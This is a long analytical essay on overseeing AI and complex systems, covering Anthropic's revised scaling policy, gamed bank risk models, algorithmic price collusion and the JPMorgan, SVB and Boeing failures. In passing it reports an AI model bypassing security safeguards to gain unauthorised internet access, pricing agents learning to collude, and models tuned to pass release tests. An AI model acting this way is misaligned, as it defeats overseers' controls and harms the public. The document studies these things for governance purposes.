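The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that advocates better management of AI risks, and one of them helped to write the standard they used. They scored the commitments in the documents, not what companies did. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so rivals had already shown that much stronger commitments were possible. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Boards can close the governance gap without advances in technical research.

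The law may discourage companies from making precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we will stop at two breaches" is easier to fine than one that writes "we may consider stopping".

For any framework, directors can ask who sets the thresholds, who may change them and what is left for the board to decide. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February answers all three questions. It also involves the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board.

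| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and whether development or release may go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the trust |
| The same decision, when the argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose | The board and the trust must also approve the risk report |
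| Changes to the policy, including its thresholds | The chief executive and the officer propose them; the board approves them after consulting the trust |

The board therefore controls the wording of the limits, as the bank's board does in the invented case, but executives normally decide whether a particular model is within them. A board could use the committee that the White House accord calls for to question that decision before the company releases the model.

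Anthropic has since given the trust more power. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes.

### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

The February version also removed the best-known stopping rule in the industry. Anthropic had described its earlier policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that this commitment implied the company would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The new policy keeps the existing protections but turns many of the stronger ones planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry.

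Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and has, or is about to have, a highly capable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then match them. In practice, both commitments depend on Anthropic's judgement of what other companies are doing.

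Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results could not show that the risk was high either. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and future security requirements that no company could easily meet alone.

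When reaching a threshold triggers demanding requirements, a company also has an incentive not to declare that a model has reached it, as Williams and Freund point out about Anthropic's old policy. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold and the next with a single one, based on the higher of the two. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's sabotage risks, although its policy had not required one, so the change was not simply a way to avoid scrutiny. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had moved the threshold because it was badly designed or because a model was getting close to it.

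Many critics saw the removal as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports that some outsiders now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest it could have required board approval to release any model above a certain capability level.

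Defenders of the revision answer that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep.

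They are right about honesty, but the change still removed a valuable constraint. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a stopping rule is meant to bind people before the pressure arrives. The old rule specified an action, though nobody could read its measure with confidence. The new policy replaced it with regular risk reports and public safety goals with target dates. Some of these goals are quite precise. One was to build an internal system that could find ways round Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, and missing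 one does not oblige it to stop anything.

Anthropic can still pause by choice. On 30 November 2026 it delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its models bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

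The delay weakens the prediction that Anthropic would never let safety interfere with its business plans. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down and for laws that would bind every developer. Such laws would address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own rule. For now, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. This commitment sets a date and an action, but the company still judges its own progress.

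## What senior regulators must watch across firms

A law that binds every AI developer, as Amodei proposes, would give them all the same test to pass. The regulator who enforces it has to ask how firms will adapt to the rule and what their systems do in combination, two questions that no single firm's board sees enough to answer.

### A rule gives firms something to optimise

Economists at the Bank of England had found a fairly steady relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, which seemed to offer a way to control the money supply. The relationship broke down after 1971, when the authorities lifted limits on bank lending and banks began to compete harder for deposits. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

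Regulators find it harder than boards to recover from such a failure. A board can withdraw a bad sales target at its next meeting, but a regulator may need years to change a rule, while firms employ specialists to study it.

### German banks' estimates of default

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The international rules of 1988, called Basel I, required the same share of capital for ordinary company loans, however risky the company. Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks with approved models base that share on their own estimate of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, so a lower estimate meant less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the effect in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in its data chose this option.

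German supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's capital charge could depend on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. Banks reported estimates for both. Because many companies borrowed from more than one bank, the researchers could compare two estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year, one from a bank that could lower its capital charge by estimating low and one from a bank that could not.

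The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%, so a loan that should have needed €8 million of capital would have needed €6.6 million to €7 million. The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Estimates that had no effect on capital did not show the same bias.

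The banks charged higher interest on the group of loans with the low estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of their sample. Still, the higher rates count against the innocent explanation that the 2009 recession surprised the banks. A surprise would also have affected both kinds of loan, and the gap lasted until the data ended in 2012. It was widest where banks had the most to gain, including at banks short of capital.

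When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate did not change significantly, but the models did worst on loans made after the reform. One possible reason is that staff had less incentive to record bad news that did not appear in a borrower's accounts. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and a supervisor who looked for an employee falsifying numbers might have found nobody. The models had also passed the supervisors' checks on past data, but the rule then changed the conditions in which banks used them.

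### Crude rules have costs too

Defenders of risk-sensitive rules can point out that a flat charge gives banks a reason to make risky loans, which pay more interest than safe ones but need the same capital. The reform did push lending in the intended direction. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low estimated risk. But these were also the companies whose risk the banks underestimated most. New loans under the model-based rules were at least as risky as loans under the flat charge, yet needed much less capital.

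The study shows that a more precise rule needs more enforcement, and that the gain in precision can disappear without it. It does not establish that Germany should have kept the flat charge, because it did not compare the costs with the benefits of extra lending.

A compromise is to keep the models and add a crude limit. Under the final Basel III rules, a bank can't use its models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. This limits, but doesn't eliminate, what banks can gain from low estimates. The correction has been slow. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that Britain published its final version of the package in January 2026 and that US authorities were still at the proposal stage in March.

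### Safety tests as a condition of release

Suppose a law allows a developer to release an AI model only if the model scores low enough on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Before the law takes effect, a low score is some evidence that the model knows little. Afterwards, developers will train and select models with the test in mind, and a low score may mean only that the model refuses questions phrased like those in the test.

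Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model passes by luck. If a model that should fail has a 10% chance of passing, a developer that submits ten slightly different versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent.

A firm may go as far as designing its products to cheat official tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only during them. The fraud came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road.

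The German study suggests two checks for AI. A regulator can compare the test scores that decide a release with scores from outside evaluators who use private questions and have no stake in the decision. It can also look for an equivalent of the interest rates. If a developer reports that a model is low-risk but restricts its own employees' use of it as though it were dangerous, the regulator should ask why.

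Some borrowers default every year, so bank supervisors can eventually detect a bad estimate. AI regulators can't wait for several catastrophes to find out whether a safety test works. This strengthens the case for a crude limit for AI too, such as requiring monitoring for misuse whatever the model's test score. Developers of harmless models would pay unnecessarily, just as safe borrowers did under the flat capital charge.

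### Pricing software that learns not to compete

Each firm's system can meet its objective and obey the law while the systems together harm the public. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which simple learning programs set prices in competition with one another. Each program saw its rivals' latest prices, tried various prices, and came to favour those that earned it the most profit. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

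In experiments, two competing pricing programs learned to keep prices high. Their profits typically reached 70% to 90% on a scale where 0% is the profit firms make under full competition and 100% is what a monopolist would make. When researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

Undercutting a rival is unprofitable when the rival retaliates by cutting its own price. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price and $60 at a competitive one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $150 on the first day, then $60 a day once the rival responds. After three days it has made $270, while it would have made $300 by leaving its price alone.

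The simulated market was stable and had few firms, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. With four programs the figure fell to 56%. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that the design of the learning program matters a great deal, since programs that also worked out what they would have earned at other prices ended up much closer to competition. Slow learning may no longer offer much protection. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that pricing agents built on language models reached high prices quickly, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

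Many German petrol stations began to use pricing software around 2017. An early version of a study by Assad and colleagues (2020) found that average margins rose by about 9% at stations that adopted it, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where just two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

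The researchers could not see which stations used the software or inspect the programs. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station changed its prices, so they will have misclassified some stations. Better demand forecasts might also raise margins, but they should have helped stations without competitors too, and those stations' margins did not rise. German stations must report price changes to a public database almost immediately, so rivals' prices are unusually easy to watch. The effect could be weaker in markets where prices are harder to see.

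A petrol company's board would have seen higher profits and no contact with competitors. Only someone comparing stations across the market could have noticed that margins rose where both competitors had the pricing software. Competition law deals mainly with agreements between firms and is much weaker against firms that arrive at high prices separately.

### When many firms use the same model

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, one good applicant in 8,000 is rejected by all three, or 125 in a million. If the lenders use the same model and the same data, one in 20 is rejected by all three, or 50,000 in a million. Each lender's validation report gives a 5% error rate in both cases.

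Buying models from different suppliers reduces the risk of shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were also highly correlated among the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

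A shared supplier can also cause many small problems at once. Suppose 20 banks use the same assistant, each for 1,000 conversations a month with customers in arrears, and an update raises the share it mishandles from 5% to 6%. Each bank now has about 60 bad conversations a month instead of 50, which is within the normal range of roughly 37 to 63. Together, the banks have about 1,200 instead of 1,000, which is far outside the normal range of about 940 to 1,060. A regulator who collects the same figures from every bank can therefore detect a fault that no bank could detect from its own figures.

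*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance, also argues for looking across the sector. Its concerns include lenders withdrawing from the same customers at the same time, and personal AI agents moving people's savings. An agent that switches its owner's money to a better account does what the owner wants, but if 100,000 agents each move £10,000 out of one bank on the same afternoon, the bank loses £1 billion of funding. The review's concerns are mostly forecasts based on submissions, research and interviews, and Mills does not estimate how likely they are.

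### Objectives that nobody has ranked

Regulators could also use AI to find such patterns, and perhaps to respond to them. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that it can help only to a limited extent. In work with Andreas Uthemann, he asks whether an AI system would have enough data, stable rules and a clear objective, and how bad its mistakes could be. By these criteria, AI is fairly well suited to routine supervision of individual firms but poorly suited to dealing with financial crises. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis about once in 43 years, each one is different, and governments often decide what they most want to protect only after it has started.

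A supervisor that makes banks hold more capital might, for example, cut the chance of a major bank failure this year from 4% to 2% but reduce lending by £5 billion. An AI system can help to estimate these figures. Whether it should recommend the change also depends on whether each percentage point cut in that risk is worth more than £2.5 billion of lending, and legislation seldom sets such a figure. The FCA, for instance, has to protect consumers and the integrity of markets and promote competition, with growth and international competitiveness as a secondary objective.

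Danielsson's argument is persuasive about decisions that trade one public aim against another, but much weaker about searching 20 banks' records for a change in error rates. One could reply that human officials face the same vague objectives and have no more crises to learn from, and that developers can now give a language model its aims in ordinary words, without a formula. But if officials leave the priorities vague, the model's training will determine them in a way that nobody in government chose. Officials improvise too, but they can consult ministers and explain themselves to parliament.

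The same difficulty affects rules for private systems. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to MPs from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes plans to simulate markets in which AI agents trade, to learn when the agents would copy one another and make a crisis worse. The simulations could also be used to explore how the agents' objectives should reflect public policy aims. Building those aims into the objectives would address the cause directly, but someone would have to turn "financial stability" into a quantity, and trading firms would then optimise against it.

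### Where supervisors stood in mid-2026

In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. Few used it for core decisions such as lending or trading, partly because they found it too unpredictable. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It also warned that firms deciding whether to use AI agents might ignore harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements, and asked for further work on both.

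Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach, which Breeden denied in the April letter. The MPs also wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would let regulators oversee their services to the financial sector. Breeden replied that the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not designated any company. Like the EU's DORA, the regime mainly targets failures and disruption, so it may do little about a model that runs without fault but leads many firms to make the same mistake.

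Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) reports that Breeden said on 30 June that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to check everything such agents do. Reuters described this as a potential move away from the Bank's long-held view that existing rules were enough.

Mills, whose review appeared a week later, thinks the overall framework is still sound but supervision has to extend beyond individual firms. The review recommends closer coordination between authorities, a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms, and AI tools that monitor outcomes across the market in near real time. It leaves the decisions to the FCA's board. The FCA welcomed the review and defended its existing approach, which relies on broad principles and holding named senior managers accountable.

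In 2024, the Financial Stability Board identified dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets as vulnerabilities, but its draft sound practices of June 2026 mainly address how individual firms adopt AI. Mills observes that international bodies have not yet tried to set comprehensive standards, although a fault in a widely used model could affect many countries at once.

### Who can check the firms' answers

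Supervisors need specialists to do any of this. Many banks that use their own capital models have more than 100. If each of the 45 German banks that use such models had 100, and a specialist needed four weeks to examine each model, checking every model once would take about 390 specialists a year. German supervisors could not examine every model at once and generally took applications in the order they arrived.

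A regulator without its own AI specialists has to rely on the firm's, as US aviation regulators relied on Boeing's staff to assess its flight-control software. The Mills review recommends that the FCA build its own ability to assess AI models, work more closely with the AI Security Institute and train its staff, but does not estimate how many specialists this would take. Pooling experts in one public institute is sensible when regulators cannot match AI companies' salaries. Each regulator still needs some of its own, because AI experts may know little about the products it oversees, such as mortgages.

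Comparing firms can also save supervisors work. The European Banking Authority regularly has banks estimate the risk of the same portfolios, so that supervisors can concentrate on the outliers. A regulator could send the same 500 invented loan applications to every lender. The results would show which lenders were unusually lenient and which applicants all of them rejected. Firms might learn to recognise the invented cases, so the regulator would have to change them often and check the results against real lending.

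Mills proposes using AI to sort firms' submissions, test their evidence and draft requests for information, while human supervisors make the decisions. This carries two risks that firms also face. If banks use AI to write their submissions and the regulator uses AI to score them, the score becomes another proxy to optimise. And if both use the same supplier's model, the regulator may miss the same errors as the bank.

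### Questions for a whole sector

A senior regulator can put these questions to staff, who will need information from many firms to answer them.

1. When several firms estimate the same risk, whose figure is lowest, and what does that firm gain from it? In Germany, underestimation was greatest where it saved the most capital.
2. Do firms' own prices and precautions match the risk they report to us?
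3. How many versions of a system failed the test before one passed? Firms should have to report every attempt.
4. Which customers does every firm turn away? Error rates from individual firms cannot show this.
5. Did prices or margins rise after competitors adopted similar software, and did they rise where a firm had no competitors? An increase only where firms compete is a reason to investigate.
6. If the most widely used model failed or changed tonight, which services would be affected, and could all the firms switch to another supplier at the same time? Each firm's contingency plan may depend on the same alternative.
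7. When two of our public aims conflict, which one gives way, and who decided that? If nobody has, no AI system should make that choice for us.
8. Who on our own staff could show that a firm's answer was wrong, without the firm's help?

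## Three failures of understanding at the top: JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing

The US aviation regulator had too few specialists who could check Boeing's answers when it approved the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other. Examiners at the Federal Reserve found faults at Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank collapsed before they forced it to correct them. JPMorgan Chase employed some of the most experienced risk managers in banking and still lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio it described as protection. Official inquiries into all three cases obtained internal emails and records, which show much of what people knew at the time.

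In each of these cases, a technical system met the target that managers cared about while a danger grew, and a simple question could have revealed that the target did not account for it. That makes the cases relevant to overseeing AI, although none involved modern AI. The main difference is that people, rather than a training process, found ways to meet the target.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

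JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office had a small team in London that ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank said the portfolio would protect it in a credit crisis.

At the end of 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets before stricter capital rules arrived. The obvious way was to close some positions, but one trader estimated that closing about a third of the portfolio would cost slightly more than $500 million, according to the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force* (2013), the bank's own inquiry. The office also wanted to avoid losses, and its managers did not decide which aim had priority. The traders tried to achieve both by adding new positions that they expected to offset the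 old ones.

The portfolio tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months, as the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The new positions did not offset the old ones as the traders had expected, and the risk-weighted assets rose.

In mid-January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of possible trading losses. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. According to the request he received, the office had developed an improved model and expected approval for it by the end of the month. When the new model took effect, the office's value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million.

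The task force later found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying figures from one to the next by hand. The model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had moved, mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct calculation divides the change, 4, by the average, 102, which gives 3.9%. The formula instead divided by the sum, 204, which gives 2.0%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the formula halved every movement and made the market look half as volatile. The task force thought this mistake had probably lowered the value-at-risk, but it did not establish how much of the overnight fall came from the mistake and how much from the model's design.

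The bank's model reviewers could have caught the problem. They required only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results closely enough. They also knew about the manual spreadsheets and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate them, which it never did. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised its published figure for the office's average first-quarter value-at-risk from $67 million to $129 million.

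Other measures showed the danger much more clearly. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The portfolio's estimated loss from a slight rise in the cost of insuring against default reached more than ten times its limit. In late February, a separate model that the bank used to calculate capital projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the figures looked like "garbage".

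The final loss was almost exactly what that model had projected. The match is partly a coincidence, since the model estimated an extreme loss, not a likely one. But the model correctly showed that losses of this size were possible, and the office treated its result as a fault to correct. In a March email to colleagues titled "Optimizing regulatory capital", one of the office's mathematicians proposed dividing the positions between two books in whatever way produced the lowest capital charge.

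### What Dimon and the board heard

The task force concluded that the office had failed to escalate the problem to the bank's senior management and board, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The task force also found that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". JPMorgan Chase's earlier presentation, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), had called the office's judgement, execution and escalation "poor".

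Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, considered the task force lenient towards Dimon and called its report an inside job. The criticism is reasonable, because the bank's own managers wrote the report. The Senate subcommittee, which had its own access to documents and witnesses, was much harsher and found that the bank had misinformed investors and regulators. On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million. Three days later Dimon dismissed press reports about the portfolio as "a complete tempest in a teapot". The two inquiries still agree on the main facts about the model.

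Asking "Which positions did we close to halve the risk?" would have exposed the problem. The answer was none, because the traders were adding positions. The question requires no knowledge of derivatives, and Dimon had good reason to ask it, since the request he approved stated that a new model would soon bring the risk figure down.

The office believed that the old model overstated the risk, and a lower figure from a new model may be correct. But the bank could have run both models for three months and compared each with the portfolio's daily losses before relying on the new one.

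The inquiries do not record anyone senior asking this question in January. The Senate subcommittee also criticised the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, for failing to question the new model or investigate the breaches. The OCC had received reports showing the limit breach and the fall that followed.

### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate limits

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money faster than the bank could lend it. Most of this money was uninsured. The bank put much of it into long-term securities when interest rates were very low, and the securities lost value when rates rose in 2022.

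The bank measured this risk using net interest income and the economic value of equity. Net interest income is the difference between the interest a bank earns and the interest it pays, usually projected over the next year. The economic value of equity is today's value of everything the bank will receive minus today's value of everything it will pay. A bank with long-term bonds and interest-free deposits can look safe on the first measure and very exposed on the second. If rates rise, its bonds pay the same interest this year but would sell for much less.

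The Silicon Valley Bank board's risk appetite statement used only net interest income, and tested it only for a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point over a year. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, describes how management concentrated on this measure and on profits. The review's *Executive Summary* reports that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk.

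The second measure had breached the bank's internal limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 management dealt with the latest breach by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there. An example with invented figures shows why this worked. A bank has $100 in bonds and $90 in deposits, so its equity is $10. Its limit is a 15% loss of equity value if interest rates rise by one percentage point. The bonds' duration, which is roughly the average wait for their payments, is four years. Such a rise cuts their value by about 1% for each year of duration, or $4. The deposits, which are a liability, also fall in value, because money on which the bank pays no interest becomes more useful to it as rates rise. The longer the bank expects to keep the deposits, the bigger this offset.

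| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of bonds | Fall in value of deposits | Loss of equity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4.00 | $0.90 | $3.10, or 31% |
| 2 years | $4.00 | $1.80 | $2.20, or 22% |
| 3 years | $4.00 | $2.70 | $1.30, or 13% |

Moving from two years to three ends the breach, although the bank's bonds and deposits are the same. If customers then withdraw their money sooner than before, the true position is closer to the first row.

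Silicon Valley Bank did roughly this. It based the change on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve considered this poor support, because many of the deposits were new and customers usually move their money sooner when rates rise. Customers did move their money sooner during 2022, and the measure was soon over its limit again.

The bank also removed its protection against rising rates. In March 2022 it began selling its hedges, contracts that would gain value if rates rose. The sales produced an immediate profit, and management was more worried that a recession would lower rates and reduce the bank's income. In July it sold the last of the hedges protecting its income. This was sensible on the one measure in the board's risk appetite statement, but it worsened the bank's exposure on the other measure.

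Management treated a shortage of cash in a similar way. The bank ran its own stress test of whether it could meet withdrawals for 30 days, and at the end of August 2022 it was about $18 billion short. In October it changed two assumptions in the test. One change reduced the amount it needed by about $8 billion, and the other by about $5 billion. The bank also took steps to reduce the shortage itself, such as borrowing more, but had not completed them when it failed.

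### What the bank's directors saw

The board's risk committee heard that the economic value of equity was over its limit, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew. Management did not properly set out the cash problem in its board papers until November 2022.

Silicon Valley Bank's internal checks on management were weak. The financial risk team worked with the business more than it challenged its decisions. Internal auditors had reported problems with the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, and the bank did not fill the post until December.

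A director could have asked, "What did we buy or sell to get back within the limit?" Here too the answer would have been "nothing" or, worse, that the bank was selling its hedges. Most directors may not have known about the limit. The risk committee did, so it had the best chance to ask, but the bank responded by changing the model.

Even directors who had never heard of the economic value of equity could have exposed the problem by asking a second question, "How well did last year's forecast of our income turn out?" The bank did not back-test its interest-rate models. Until late 2022, they predicted that higher rates would raise its net interest income. Management then told supervisors that income was about to fall.

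On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion on securities it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together equalled about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Its interest-rate losses destroyed it so quickly because most customers were uninsured, many knew one another, and they tried to leave at once.

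### Supervisors who saw the breaches

The Federal Reserve's examiners had seen the breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. In 2020 one of them proposed a written comment on the bank's failure to report breaches upwards and correct them. Supervisors did not issue a formal finding requiring the bank to fix any of this. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal report on the last quarter of 2021 also noted that the bank was over its limit.

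In January 2022 Silicon Valley Bank told its supervisors that it was considering changing the deposit assumption. The change did not match the bank's own experience, but the supervisors recorded no concern. They considered a full examination of its interest-rate risk that year, but postponed it to make time for work on governance and liquidity. The bank failed before the new date, the third quarter of 2023.

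Several things slowed Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. One examiner often had to cover interest rates and several other subjects in two or three weeks. Supervisors treated the bank's profits as making up for its poor risk management. They had rated it satisfactory in 2021 and were reluctant to reverse that within months. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had been working for more than seven months on an agreement that would have committed it to broad improvements.

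The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself, but it had little reason to invent evidence against its own examiners. Its criticism of looser rules and gentler supervision from 2018 onwards is most open to dispute, because Michael Barr, who led the review, took charge of supervision in 2022 and was judging his predecessor's policies.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without training in a flight simulator, which is expensive and takes pilots off their routes. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

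The new aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. A sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle became too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

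The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people respectively, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, the use of a single sensor was first on its list of safety issues.

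A calculation with invented figures shows how much a second sensor can help. Suppose each sensor gives a dangerously false reading on one flight in 100,000, and airlines make a million flights a year. With one sensor, MCAS would wrongly push the nose down on about ten flights a year. If it compared two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, it would make this mistake only if both failed in the same way on the same flight. If the failures were independent, that would happen about once in 10 billion flights.

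If MCAS had compared both sensors, it would have switched itself off on about 20 flights a year, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that handled differently from the one they knew. That could have weakened Boeing's argument that pilots needed no simulator training. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA required simulator training before the aircraft returned to service.

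### What people at Boeing knew

Boeing employees discussed the connection between MCAS and training as early as 2013. According to the minutes of one meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Those present planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

A year earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test.

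Asking what MCAS would do if its sensor was wrong would have exposed the system's main flaw. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer wrote to colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the MAX still went into service in 2017 with that weakness.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, which could move the tail about four times as far and worked at lower speeds. On the same day, the company's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. He said in his defence that his colleagues had not told him about the new version, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. If he was right, the failure to inform the FAA began with a failure to share the information inside Boeing.

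The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, and parts of it read like a prosecution. But much of it rests on Boeing's own emails and minutes, which readers can check.

### What the US regulator knew

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the second crash, it asked a panel of experts from its staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls.

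*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review panel, found that Boeing had given different pieces of information about MCAS to different groups, so it was hard for any of them to see what the system could do. The report did not find that the FAA was wholly unaware of MCAS, but the panel thought the agency's technical staff would probably have demanded a closer examination of how the system used the tail if they had known the details.

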